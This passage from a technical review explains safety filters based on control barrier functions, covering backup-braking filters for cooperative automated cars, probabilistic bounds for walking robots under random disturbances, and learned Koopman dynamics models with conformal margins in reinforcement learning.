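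The filter can never run out of admissible actions, because the backup itself is always one. Suppose that B is at least zero for every constraint and that all the cars apply the backup for one step. They then move exactly as the prediction assumed, so the new prediction is the old one without its first moment. The smallest clearance over the remaining moments cannot be lower than the smallest over all of them. Hence

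B(next) ≥ B(now) ≥ (1 − λ) B(now)

and the condition holds. The backup also respects the actuator limits by construction. If the filter chooses some other action that meets the condition, B is still at least zero at the next step, and the argument starts again from there.

The same argument rules out conflicts between constraints, such as the one the robot faced between two approaching obstacles, because one manoeuvre always satisfies the conditions for every pair of cars and every lane edge at once.

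### Dividing a constraint between two cars

The clearance between two cars depends on both cars' actions, but each car computes its own action. The cars broadcast their states and routes once per step but do not exchange planned actions. Each car in a pair can use these broadcasts to compute the backup predictions for both cars and how much the predicted clearance may shrink.

An obvious scheme gives each car half of this allowance and has it check its own movement against the other's predicted braking position. The scheme is exact in continuous time but can fail over a finite time step, because both cars may depart from their predicted positions and the direction of the shortest line between their rectangles changes as they turn. Two departures that are each acceptable alone can therefore together use up more than the clearance between the cars.

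Xu and colleagues fix the direction in advance, using the line of shortest distance between the two predicted rectangles, and measure both cars' departures along it. Distances along a single direction add up, so if each car stays within its share of the allowance, the pair stays within the total.

For example, if the two braking predictions come within 2.1 m of each other, B is 2 m after subtracting the required 10 cm, and with λ = 0.5 the cars may use 1 m of it. A car gets a larger share if the other is ahead of it, since the car behind is the one closing the gap. If one car follows 10 m behind another, measured between their centres, the rear car may come 76 cm closer than its braking prediction and the front car 24 cm, which leaves at least 1.1 m between them. Any two shares that add up to one would preserve the guarantee. However, dividing the allowance into shares makes the filter reject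 some pairs of actions that would be safe together, such as those in which one car exceeds its share while the other leaves some of its own unused.

The clearance between turning rectangles is not linear in the action, so the exact problem is not a quadratic program. The filter instead solves an approximate program with slack, then checks the answer against the exact conditions without slack. If the answer fails, the filter tries up to three corrections, and if those also fail, it applies the backup, which Xu and colleagues call a *fallback*. The slack cannot weaken the guarantee, because every action must pass the exact check before it reaches the car.

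### Other filters with a backup plan

Older methods also keep a fallback manoeuvre available. Bastani (2019) introduced *model predictive shielding* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*. The method simulates the nominal action for one step and the backup policy after that. If the backup brings the machine safely to a state where it can remain, the machine takes the nominal action. Otherwise it follows the backup for that step. With λ = 1, the barrier condition of Xu and colleagues is the same test. But when an action fails, shielding replaces it with full braking, while the barrier filter projects it.

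*Predictive safety filters* search for a manoeuvre instead of using a fixed one. The filter in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) looks for a sequence of actions that ends in a set of states already known to be safe, and applies only the first action. If it finds no new sequence, it follows the rest of the last one that worked. The sequence can include swerving as well as braking, so the filter can permit actions that a braking backup would rule out. The search is also much larger, because it covers every future action in the sequence as well as the current one. Xu and colleagues did not include a predictive filter in their comparison.

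The most similar method is the *backup barrier* with a fixed horizon. In *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) impose barrier conditions at moments along a backup prediction of fixed length, which must end in a known safe set. They also prove that the backup always satisfies these conditions. For the double integrator approaching a wall, with full braking as the backup, their construction gives exactly the stopping-distance condition from the previous section. The designer must choose the prediction length and find the final safe set. Xu and colleagues avoid both tasks by predicting until all the cars have stopped, since stopped cars that aren't touching will stay that way.

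*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) argues that all these filters that rely on a fixed backup share the weakness of evaluating the nominal policy only through the backup manoeuvre. A car may be too close to an obstacle to brake in time but still easily able to steer into an empty lane. A filter whose backup is braking treats that state as unsafe and prevents the car from entering it. This makes the filter more restrictive than necessary but no less safe.

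### Eleven filters on the same policies

Xu and colleagues tested their filter on ten policies that drove fast and collided often because their training had stopped after 100 of 500 rounds. Five had trained on a roundabout and five on an intersection without traffic lights, both copied from real roads in Aachen, Germany. Each policy drove in three one-minute simulations on each map, for a total of 60 runs per filter. The roundabout had 16 cars and the intersection had 12. The collision count includes contact with lane edges, and a collision between two cars counts twice.

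A run "lost the guarantee" if B was negative for some constraint at any step, meaning that braking was no longer guaranteed to keep the required clearance. The last column gives the number of cars that completed their route per second.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Fallbacks per 1000 vehicle-steps | Cars per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | – | 0.87 |
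| *One step ahead* | | | | |
| Simplified lane geometry | 1.22 | 60 | – | 0.75 |
| Exact geometry | 0.61 | 60 | – | 0.91 |
| Cars as discs | 0.47 | 60 | – | 1.04 |
| Smoothed polygon distance | 0.38 | 60 | – | 0.91 |
| Distance by convex optimisation | 0.25 | 60 | – | 1.12 |
| *With a backup* | | | | |
| Fixed-horizon backup barrier | 0 | 14 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
| New barrier, half shares | 0 | 4 | 4.7 | 1.21 |
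| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| New barrier, one central program | 0 | 0 | 7.4 | 1.21 |
| New barrier, cars as capsules | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 1.20 |
| New barrier, complete | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

The one-step filter with exact geometry had 0.61 collisions per km. The new barrier, which looks ahead, had none even when it replaced each car's rectangle with a capsule, a slightly larger shape with rounded ends. Looking ahead therefore prevented the collisions, while exact geometry mainly reduced fallbacks, from 6.9 to 3.3 per 1000. Three other one-step filters did better than the one with exact geometry; they used cruder or smoothed geometry for at least part of the problem, or computed distance differently.

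Every collision under a one-step filter followed a step with an infeasible program, whereas most collisions in Kim's simulations occurred although the solver had reported no problem. Infeasibility still could not have been used as an alarm here, because the one-step filters needed slack in 18% to 59% of steps, and most of those steps did not lead to a collision. Most collisions were with lane edges, except under the filter that computes distances by convex optimisation. Limited steering probably contributes to this, because a car with its wheels at the 35° limit needs 0.6 s to straighten them at the maximum steering rate, and a one-step condition does not account for that time.

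The fixed-horizon barrier and the new barrier with half shares had no collisions but lost the guarantee in 14 and 4 runs, respectively. At the worst moment, the predicted braking manoeuvre would have fallen short of the required clearance by 1.21 m. The cars avoided collisions because they did not all brake at that moment, or because later actions restored the clearance. Collision rates alone would not distinguish these two filters from the complete one.

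Shielding kept its guarantee in every run but fell back on full braking about 20 times as often as the complete filter, at 65.7 fallbacks per 1000 vehicle-steps compared with 3.3. With 16 cars each choosing an action ten times a second, that is about ten fallbacks a second across the roundabout, compared with one every two seconds for the complete filter. Traffic flowed almost equally well under both, so the extra braking would affect passengers more than journey times.

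Computing all the actions in one central program brought no benefit. It took 81 ms per step on average, compared with 13 ms when each car computed its own action, and with 20 or more cars it exceeded the 100 ms available. It also fell back to braking more often, because it did so for both cars of a pair when their shared condition failed.

The new filter had no collisions whether λ was 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, and only the lowest value slowed traffic, to 1.02 cars per second. In Kim's double-integrator simulations, by contrast, safety depended heavily on the gain. With a valid barrier, the designer can choose λ for efficiency.

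The zeros for the new filter are less informative than the other rows because the simulator moves the cars with the same equations that the filter uses for its predictions. The theorem's assumptions therefore hold by construction, and a collision would have revealed a programming error or a mistake in the proof.

### Training with the barrier

Xu and colleagues also used the barrier to improve the policies. The simplest way is to turn it into a reward that penalises a nominal action according to how far it violates the barrier condition, without running a filter. Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, had already done this with a one-step condition. They scored policies at an intersection by the number of cars that got through, minus collisions and a penalty for discomfort. Averaged over all the reward settings they tried, their policies scored 7.2, while policies trained with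 a reward based on time to collision (the time until two cars would meet at their current velocities) scored −2.3. With the best setting for each reward, the scores were 8.5 and 7.7, so much of the advantage came from the barrier reward being easier to tune.

The longer look-ahead made a larger difference. Xu and colleagues trained ten policies with each of three rewards and ran them without a filter. The table gives their collisions per km.

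| Reward in training | On the map used in training | On the other map |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.86 | 1.27 |
| One-step barrier | 0.71 | 1.61 |
| Backup-horizon barrier | 0.05 | 0.59 |

The two barrier rewards measure clearance in the same way and differ only in the condition for a penalty. The one-step reward penalises an action when a violation is imminent, which may be too late for the car to avoid it. The backup-horizon reward penalises the earlier action after which braking no longer suffices. But there were still 0.59 collisions per km on the unfamiliar map, so the reward cannot replace the filter.

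The filter can also run while a policy adapts to a new map. Xu and colleagues took the ten unsafe policies from the filter comparison and trained each for another 100 rounds on each map. They added a correction penalty, partly because training through a filter can stall when the filter maps many nominal actions to the same action. No collisions occurred during this training with any of the three backup-based filters they tried. Training without a filter produced 2.29 collisions per km with the time-to-collision reward and 0.96 with the backup-horizon reward.

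The policies also became safer when Xu and colleagues ran them without the filter, with 0.04 collisions per km, down from 0.89 before the extra training. (The same policies had 1.39 in the filter comparison, so the size of the fall is meaningful only within this test.) Training with the time-to-collision reward and no filter only reduced the rate to 0.59. The number of cars completing their routes rose from 0.86 to 1.02 per second, so the policies had not simply learned to stand still.

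Shielding produced an equally safe policy, with 0.04 collisions per km, and the fixed-horizon barrier came close, with 0.07. The choice among backup-based filters therefore had little effect on what the policies learned. With the new filter turned back on, its intervention rate was 6.1%, down from 13.7%, and fallbacks fell from 3.1 to 0.23 per 1000 vehicle-steps. However, 0.04 collisions per km is still one every 25 km, so the trained policies are far from safe enough to drive without a filter.

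### A comparison with human drivers

For the last test, Xu and colleagues used drone recordings of human drivers on the same roundabout. They selected 112 periods with only cars and vans on the road and replaced all 1,264 vehicles with simulated ones. Each simulated vehicle entered at the recorded time, place and speed and followed the route of the driver it replaced. The policies had already adapted to this roundabout, and the filter was on.

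The simulated vehicles had no collisions, and B never fell below zero. Their median travel time was 10.3 s, compared with 12.0 s for human drivers, and about 90% of the time saved came before the merge. Of the simulated vehicles, 2.0% stopped before entering the ring, compared with 13.8% of the human drivers. Their ride was rougher, with jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) about four times as high as for the humans, because neither the reward nor the filter penalised jerk.

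The policies gained time by entering gaps that human drivers leave open. Human drivers were equally likely to enter or wait when a circulating car was 3.9 s away, whereas for the policies this gap was 1.4 s. In one recorded scene, a driver waited 5.4 s for three circulating cars to pass. The simulated car entered ahead of the first, which had to brake from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s.

On a German roundabout, the circulating car normally has right of way, but the filter contains no such rule. It permits any entry after which all the cars could still stop in time. The simulated cars also had the exact state and route of every nearby car, which the human drivers lacked. The 14% saving therefore measures the benefit of a fully connected and cooperative fleet, and is weak evidence of how the policies would perform among human drivers.

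### Uncooperative drivers, lost messages and real cars

The guarantee holds only if every vehicle runs the same filter and stays within its share of each constraint. If a human had been driving the circulating car and had not braked, the guarantee would not have covered the entering car. *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (2025) assumes that the cars ahead of a single self-driving car behave in the worst possible way. That assumption suits mixed traffic better, but it requires larger gaps, and small gaps produced most of the time saving at the roundabout. Xu and colleagues leave mixed traffic, pedestrians and cyclists to future work.

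The cars must also receive one another's messages without loss or delay. The barrier filter for motorway merging in *Decentralized Merging Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2025) relies on the standard safety message that connected cars broadcast ten times a second. At that rate, one lost message leaves a car without fresh data for a full control step, in which another car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m, and several losses in a row are worse. *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (2025) models platoons in which a car keeps using the last acceleration value it received, and notes that a collision may follow if the car does not learn of braking in time.

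*LAST-V2X* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of communication failure. A message may be old, which the receiver can detect from its timestamp. It may look current but be wrong. Or there may be no message, for example because a car has no transmitter.

The backup-horizon filter should handle old messages best. Braking satisfies a car's own conditions whatever the other cars do, so a car that stops receiving messages can brake to a standstill without breaking the guarantee, as long as the others still receive its messages and obey their own filters. This follows from the proof, but Xu and colleagues did not test it. Their method has no comparable protection against the other two failures. A wrong position would make the filter's prediction wrong, and the filter would impose no constraint for a car that had sent nothing.

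Wu and colleagues offer a suitable test for such failures. They run each scenario twice, once with degraded messages and once with true information, and attribute a failure to communication only if it occurs in the first run but not the second.

The guarantee also assumes that real cars move as the model predicts. On a wet road, a car might brake at only 4 m/s², which would lengthen its stopping distance at 50 km/h from about 17 m to 25 m. In the earlier example, the filter predicts that the moving car will stop 3 m short of a stationary car, but with this weaker braking it would hit the stationary car at about 20 km/h. The required clearance leaves little room for error, since a car at 50 km/h covers 10 cm in 7 ms. The guarantee also holds only at the control steps, not during the 0.1 s between them.

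Delay has a similar effect. In a cruise-control simulation in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026), a filter whose predictions used the correct actuator delay kept a safe distance, while one set to half the true delay, with no added margin, violated its constraint. Wabersich and Zeilinger warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) that small model errors can also make a predictive filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem that always has a solution and guides the system back to states where the filter works.

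An experiment with model cars suggests that collision rates can be much higher in reality than in simulation. In *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran unfiltered policies from the same training software in three settings, with three cars and 27 runs in each. The policies had 0.37 collisions between cars per 100 m in the basic simulator, 2.10 in a more detailed simulation fitted to recordings of the real cars, and 4.49 on the 1:18-scale cars themselves. The results varied widely between runs. The last two settings also used an extra controller to follow the planned path, so the increase from 0.37 to 2.10 does not come from realism alone.

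These rates are for policies without a filter, which might have prevented many of the collisions. But the basic simulator uses the same type of vehicle model as the filter's predictions, with commands that take effect instantly and without noise. Xu and colleagues plan to test the filter in their lab, where measurements of delay and position error could show how much larger the 10 cm clearance has to be.

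## A walking robot under random disturbances

A larger clearance can compensate for errors in position and timing if engineers know how large those errors can get, but some disturbances have no known maximum. A walking robot lands each foot slightly off target, on ground that may tilt or slip. Engineers usually model such errors with a normal distribution, which gives some probability to an error of any size. Under that model, no clearance rules out a collision, and a filter can at best make one unlikely.

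### Why certainty is out of reach

Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024) give a minimal example in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*. A system can choose its next position freely, but a random error with a standard deviation of 1 is added to that position, and the safe set runs from −1 to 1. Even with the best action, aiming for the middle, the system lands outside the safe set 32% of the time on each step. The probability of having left the safe set at least once is 53% after two steps and approaches 100% as the number of steps grows.

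Weaker noise only delays the system's exit from a bounded set. In *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) explain that a disturbance large enough to push the system out in one step will eventually occur.

A 2021 paper by Andrew Clark stated that a barrier condition for randomly disturbed systems ensures safety with probability one. Clark later co-wrote a correction, *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023), which uses a toy example to show that the theorem and its proof are invalid. The correction restores the probability-one guarantee for another type of barrier in continuous time, but notes that this result depends on unbounded actions, which no motor can supply.

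The relevant measure of safety is therefore the *K-step exit probability*, the probability that the system leaves the safe set (h < 0) at any of the first K steps. Counting failures in test episodes gives an estimate of this probability, but the bounds below come from a model of the disturbance.

### Ville's inequality and the worst case

A *martingale* is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. In a *supermartingale*, the expected next value is at most the present one, as in a game that favours the house. In a *c-martingale*, the expected next value is at most c above the present one.

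With random disturbances, a filter cannot dictate the next value of h, but it can constrain the expected value, written E. It enforces one of two conditions:

E[h(next)] ≥ (1 − η) h(now)

E[h(next)] ≥ h(now) − c

The first requires the discrete barrier condition to hold on average. The second is called the c-martingale form because it makes −h a c-martingale. When c = 0, the expected clearance never falls.

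The older bounds use an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. If a supermartingale is never negative and starts at W₀, the probability that it ever exceeds a level L is at most W₀/L. For example, a gambler who starts a fair game with €10 and cannot go into debt has at most a 10% chance of ever holding more than €100.

Using this for safety requires a nonnegative quantity that rises as safety falls, such as B − h if h has an upper limit B. Leaving the safe set means B − h exceeds B, so with c = 0 the exit probability is at most 1 − h(x₀)/B, where x₀ is the starting state. For positive c, the bound is 1 − (h(x₀) − cK)/B, which grows linearly with the number of steps K. The bound from the standard certificate in *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (2026) also grows linearly. For the first condition, the bound is 1 − (1 − η)^K h(x₀)/B.

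These bounds are often too weak to be useful. Distance to an obstacle in an open field has no upper limit, so Ville's inequality does not apply to it. Where a limit exists, the size of the noise affects the bound only through c. A robot that starts 1 m from the nearest wall in a hall where the clearance can reach 5 m gets a bound of 80%, whether its errors are millimetres or centimetres.

The alternative is to plan for the worst case. Suppose that h never falls short of its expected value by more than δ in one step. *Input-to-state safety* then guarantees a larger set than the original one: under the first condition, a system that starts safe always keeps

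h ≥ −δ/η

With δ = 0.1 m and η = 0.1, the robot may end up 1 m beyond the boundary, but never further. An engineer could compensate by drawing the boundary 1 m away from every obstacle, but this would close many passages. The guarantee is certain, but it assumes the worst case, in which every error is as large as possible and in the harmful direction. It also fails if the disturbance has no limit. *Input-to-State Stability in Probability* (Culbertson, Cosner and colleagues, 2023) develops a probabilistic version of the related stability property for that case and applies it to a two-legged robot on steps of random height.

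### The bound from Freedman's inequality

Cosner, Culbertson and Ames use more information about the disturbance. They assume two limits, which hold at every step:

- δ is the most by which h can fall short of its expected value.
- σ² is the largest variance of the next value of h, given the past.

The derivation is easiest with c = 0. Let the shortfall at each step be the expected value of h minus its actual value, and let M be the sum of all shortfalls so far, divided by δ. Shortfalls average zero, so M is a martingale that starts at zero. Since h is never expected to fall, only shortfalls can bring it down, and it can drop from h(x₀) to zero only if M reaches at least h(x₀)/δ. Each step adds at most 1 to M, and the variances over K steps add up to at most σ²K/δ².

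David Freedman's inequality of 1975 covers exactly this situation. If each step adds at most 1 and the variances add up to at most ξ², the probability that M ever reaches a level a is at most

H(a, ξ) = (ξ²/(a + ξ²))^(a + ξ²) · e^a

The proof uses the process exp(γM − (e^γ − 1 − γ)V), where γ is any positive number and V is the variance accumulated so far. This process is a supermartingale that starts at 1 and is never negative, so the argument behind Ville's inequality applies without any upper limit on h. When M first reaches a, the process is at least exp(γa − (e^γ − 1 − γ)ξ²), so the probability that M reaches a is at most 1 divided by that number. Choosing γ = ln(1 + a/ξ²) minimizes this bound and gives H.

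The exit probability within K steps is therefore at most

H(m/δ, σ√K/δ)

where m is the clearance left after the falls that the filter permits. It equals h(x₀) − cK under the second condition and (1 − η)^K h(x₀) under the first.

Cosner and colleagues prove that this bound is at least as tight as Ville's when mδ ≥ σ²K and m ≤ B − 2.6δ. The first condition requires the accumulated variance to be small relative to the clearance, and the second requires that the robot not start too close to the maximum of h. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

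### A robot one metre from an obstacle

If a robot starts 1 m from an obstacle, with c = 0, δ = 0.1 m and σ = 0.02 m, then m/δ is 10 and ξ² is 0.04K. The bound is (4/14)^14 · e^10, or about 0.05%, for 100 steps and (40/50)^50 · e^10, or about 31%, for 1,000 steps.

The table adds other run lengths and gives their durations for a robot that takes three steps a second. The last column gives an estimate of the true exit probability, assuming h follows a plain random walk with normally distributed errors.

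| Steps | Duration | Freedman bound | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 s | 0.05% | 0.00004% |
| 200 | 1.1 min | 1.0% | 0.03% |
| 500 | 2.8 min | 11% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 5.6 min | 31% | 11% |
| 2,000 | 11 min | 55% | 26% |

For short runs, the bound is more than a thousand times the random-walk figure, partly because it must also hold for disturbances that are usually harmless but occasionally severe. For long runs the two are much closer, and most of the bound's rise reflects a real increase in risk. Random errors partly cancel, but their sum still spreads in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. The robot starts with only 1 m of margin, and its typical drift grows from 20 cm after 100 steps to 63 cm after 1,000.

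A failure probability therefore needs a stated duration. A robot that passes a half-minute test almost every time may still be unfit for a ten-minute errand. Because the bound depends on σ²K, better control of each step can lower it sharply. Reducing σ from 2 cm to 1 cm lowers the bound for 1,000 steps from 31% to 2%.

The filter's setting, η, matters as much. Under the first condition with η = 0.01, the filter allows the expected clearance to shrink by 1% per step, which raises the bound for 100 steps from 0.05% to 27%.

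The worst-case guarantee ends much sooner, after ten steps or about three seconds, because ten shortfalls of 10 cm use up the metre of clearance. Ville's bound does not grow with time when c = 0, but it starts high. Even after 1,000 steps, the Freedman bound is lower if the clearance can exceed about 1.5 m.

### What the simulations found

Cosner and colleagues first tested the bound on a single number that shrinks by 1% per step and receives a random disturbance between −1 and 1. They tried three disturbance distributions, with 1,000 samples of up to 400 steps for each. The bound stayed above the observed failure frequencies but was not close to them. The worst-case method guarantees only that the number stays above −100. With uniformly distributed disturbances, the number settles into a spread of about 4 around zero, so that guarantee is true but gives almost no information about normal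 operation.

The walking robot is a simplified model, an inverted pendulum whose centre of mass stays at a fixed height. The action is where to put the next foot. Random disturbances of size up to d_max shift the position and velocity at each step, and the robot has to walk past a round obstacle. The barrier is the distance from the centre of mass to the obstacle's edge, which has no upper limit, so Ville's inequality can't be used. Cosner and colleagues derived δ = (5/3)d_max and σ² = d_max²/2 from the geometry. They ran 5,000 trials at three steps a second and plotted the failure frequency beside the bound for several values of d_max and η.

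The guarantee weakens quickly as such a robot keeps walking. If it starts 1 m from the obstacle, d_max is 5 cm and the filter never lets the expected clearance fall, their formulas bound the probability of a collision at 0.02% for ten seconds of walking and 14% for a minute. Part of this increase is avoidable, because the variance limit is about twice the true variance when the obstacle is far away compared with d_max. Halving the limit would lower the one-minute bound to about 3%.

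### Tighter bounds

A filter designed around a bound that is far too high keeps the robot away from places that are safe. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions*, by Teuwen, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2025), measures this effect. They simulated a four-legged robot in a corridor 1 m wide, with sideways errors of 3 cm per step and a nominal controller that drives at the wall. Each filter had to keep the exit probability over 20 steps below a chosen tolerance. The table shows how often the robot exited in 5,000 runs with each of three filters: the Ville-based one from 2023; one for normally distributed noise from *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025), in one of the three settings tried; and their own.

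| Tolerated | Ville-based | Normal noise | Teuwen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36% | 5.4% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 2.8% | 3.7% |
| 1% | infeasible | 0.24% | 0.46% |
| 0.1% | infeasible | 0.02% | 0.02% |

All the filters met the tolerance when they were feasible, so a higher number means less unnecessary caution. The Ville-based filter fails at a 1% tolerance because its barrier is greatest in the middle of the corridor, where any error lowers it. One step of noise there reduces the barrier's expected value by 0.36%, but a tolerance of 1% over 20 steps allows only 0.05% per step. The lowest exit probability this filter can guarantee is about 7%, even for a robot that tries to stay in the middle and would almost never touch a wall.

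Teuwen and colleagues instead choose a small probability, compute the error that the robot will exceed with only that probability, and keep the robot at least that far from each wall. Their filter is still about twice as cautious as necessary, mainly because it divides the allowed probability equally between two walls, although the robot is only driven toward one.

The method builds on *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025), which requires the barrier condition to hold at each step with probability at least 1 − p. The system then stays safe for K steps with probability at least (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.1 and 20 steps, this guarantee allows failure in up to 88% of runs. Failures were far less frequent than that in 400 simulated runs.

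Mestres and colleagues also report that the Ville-based filter missed the required safety level in their corridor simulation, which seems to contradict its excessive caution in the table. The choice of η probably explains the difference. Mestres and colleagues set 1 − η = 0.01, which makes Ville's bound practically 100% and therefore uninformative, whereas Teuwen and colleagues chose η to match each tolerance.

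Two other papers address gaps in this theory. Martingale methods usually give only an upper bound on the failure probability. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) adds a lower bound, so an engineer can see how far a high upper bound might overstate the risk. In *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation*, Lin and Egerstedt (2026) drop the assumption that the robot knows its own state. They argue that a filter based only on the expected value of h acts the same however uncertain the state estimate is. Their filter subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of h, so the robot acts more cautiously as its estimates get worse.

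### Real robots

Mestres and colleagues tested their probabilistic filter on a Unitree GO2, a four-legged robot, on a course 3 m long and 1 m wide. A sideways-sloping ramp with slippery plates pushed the robot toward the edge. Without a filter, or with an ordinary barrier filter that assumed no disturbance, the robot consistently left the safe set. With the probabilistic filter, which used disturbance data from 5,000 steps on the same course, the robot stayed in the safe set in four of five runs. The improvement is clear, but with only five runs, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 70%.

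In *SHIELD* (2025), Yang, Werner and colleagues applied the Freedman bound to a humanoid, the 1.32 m tall Unitree G1. They used two walking controllers, the manufacturer's and one they trained by reinforcement learning. The filter changes the velocity command and leaves the joints to the walking controller. A neural network, trained on about six minutes of walking per controller, predicts how far the robot's motion will differ from the command. (Members of the same group had used such a network on a quadrotor with a hanging load in *Generative Modeling of Residuals for Real-Time Risk-Sensitive Safety* (2023).) The largest variance in the data serves as σ², and δ comes from the length of a footstep. The filter then solves the Freedman bound for the η that gives a chosen risk over the next K steps.

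A new block with a new η starts every K steps, and the risks of the blocks add up. In the simulations, a run lasted 2,000 steps (20 seconds) and had 200 blocks of 10 steps each. A tolerated risk of 0.5% per block adds up to 100% over a run, which guarantees nothing. The observed failures were well below the target, but Yang and colleagues measured the share of time steps with a negative h, while the target applies to blocks. A block with one bad step counts as a full failure under the target, but only a tenth of its steps count as failures in the measured share. The real gap may therefore be up to ten times smaller than it looks.

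The real robot made contact with obstacles when it followed a planned path without a filter. With an ordinary barrier filter, it either collided or took almost twice as long to reach the goal, while the new filter brought it past without contact. The robot also walked among pedestrians outdoors under joystick control. Yang and colleagues give no failure counts for these trials, and their proof covers only a single obstacle. The variance limit is based on six minutes of data, so on a surface much more slippery than any in the recordings, σ² would be too small and the computed risk too low.

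## Quadrotors and running robots with a learned dynamics model

An error limit measured from data holds only under the conditions in which the data was recorded. Training can change those conditions as much as a slippery floor can, because as the policy improves, the robot reaches states and takes actions that the data doesn't cover. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) studied this problem in simulation, using filters with dynamics models learned from data. On six control tasks, their filtered policies never broke a limit that the filter enforced. The same type of filter failed on a quadrotor that was 5% too heavy and in a narrow corridor.

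The study replaces two earlier versions, which Kushwaha and Biron audited and found unreliable. The earlier results included a 96.8% reduction in violations on a quadrotor task. The benchmark software had silently replaced the chosen starting states, so about two thirds of the 3D quadrotor's episodes began outside its tilt limit, where no barrier guarantee applies. The path the drone had to follow also exceeded the speed limit on 41% of its steps. Kushwaha and Biron corrected both faults and repeated every experiment.

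### A linear model in a larger set of variables

A *Koopman model* predicts a nonlinear system with linear equations by adding variables. Take a system with two state variables and an action u:

x₁(next) = 0.9x₁

x₂(next) = 0.5x₂ + x₁² + u

The x₁² term makes the second equation nonlinear. If we add a third variable, z₃ = x₁², then x₂(next) = 0.5x₂ + z₃ + u and z₃(next) = 0.81z₃, so all three equations are linear.

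Few robots have such an exact set of extra variables. Kushwaha and Biron approximate one with bump-shaped functions, each of which measures how close the state is to a reference state. They use 64 for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and 256 for one that moves in three dimensions. If z is the full list of variables, including the original state, the model is

z(next) ≈ Az + Bu

A least-squares fit to recorded motion gives the matrices A and B. A limit such as an altitude floor is a linear function of z, written h = c·z + d, so the barrier condition is linear in the action:

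c·(Az + Bu) + d ≥ (1 − η)h + ρ

The filter is therefore still a small quadratic program, which took at most 0.18 milliseconds per step. The original barrier condition holds for a step if the program uses no slack and the true next value of h is below the prediction by no more than the margin ρ.

Unlike the filters in earlier sections, this one has a linear slack penalty, and with a large enough weight the program uses slack only when no action satisfies every constraint. It also requires only that h not decrease further when h is already negative. This makes the program feasible more often, but the filter no longer steers the machine back into the safe set.

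The usual way to set ρ is *conformal prediction*. An engineer records the model's errors in episodes not used to fit it, then sets ρ to cover 95% of them. If the next error comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, ρ covers it with about 95% probability.

That statement applies to a single step. In an episode of 250 steps with eight constraints, an error could exceed the margin at 2,000 points. If the individual probabilities are added up to keep the total at or below 5%, each can be at most 0.0025%, and an engineer needs about 40,000 recorded errors to estimate a value that rare. With fewer, the only margin the method can justify is infinite. None of the six control tasks had enough data.

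### Why the margin fails on trained policies

*Coverage* is the share of steps on which the margin is at least as large as the model's error. On new episodes from the policy that produced the data, coverage was 94% to 96%, as intended. It was far lower on policies trained afterwards. For a 3D quadrotor following a path, the median was 31% and the worst policy had 3%. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, coverage fell as low as 0.2%.

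The cause was how Kushwaha and Biron first collected the data. They ran an already trained policy and added a little random noise to its actions, which is a common method. Such a policy nearly always takes the same action in the same state, so the data contain little information about what a different action would have done.

Suppose the true system is x(next) = x + 0.1u, and the policy that collects the data is u = −2x. Every recorded transition then satisfies x(next) = 0.8x. The model x(next) = 0.6x − 0.1u fits these data perfectly but gets the direction of the action's effect wrong. It predicts well under the same policy but badly when another policy chooses a different action.

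Adding enough noise to the actions removes this ambiguity. Here the noise had a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the actions as a whole, so only about 3% of the variance in the actions was independent of the state. In the resulting model of the 3D quadrotor, the estimated effects of the four motors on vertical speed were wrong by +37%, +352%, +92% and −238%, the last of which means that the fourth motor was modeled as pushing the drone down.

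A margin can make such a model more dangerous. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one state variable, x, and the safe set x ≥ 0. The model is dx/dt = u, but the true system is dx/dt = −(1 + x)u, so the model again has the wrong sign for the action's effect. The nominal action, u = −0.3, increases x and is always safe. A filter without a margin may weaken this action but never reverses it.

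With their settings, the margin that covers 90% of the model's errors under the nominal policy is about 1.34. The filter requires u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x, which at x = 0.5 changes the action from −0.3 to 1.09. The model predicts that x will rise, but x falls at 1.6 per second, and every run leaves the safe set. The calibration was correct for the policy that produced the data, but the margin changed the policy, and the model's errors under the new policy were all larger than the margin.

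### Better data and larger margins

To confirm the cause, Kushwaha and Biron tried three changes on two quadrotor tasks and scored each on the same recorded flights.

The first was to collect data with a noise standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 0.02. The errors in the estimated motor effects shrank to 0.1% on the 2D quadrotor and to at most 25% on the 3D one. For the policies that differed most from the data-collecting policy, coverage rose from 0–4% to 18–96% in 2D and from 17–52% to 83–98% in 3D.

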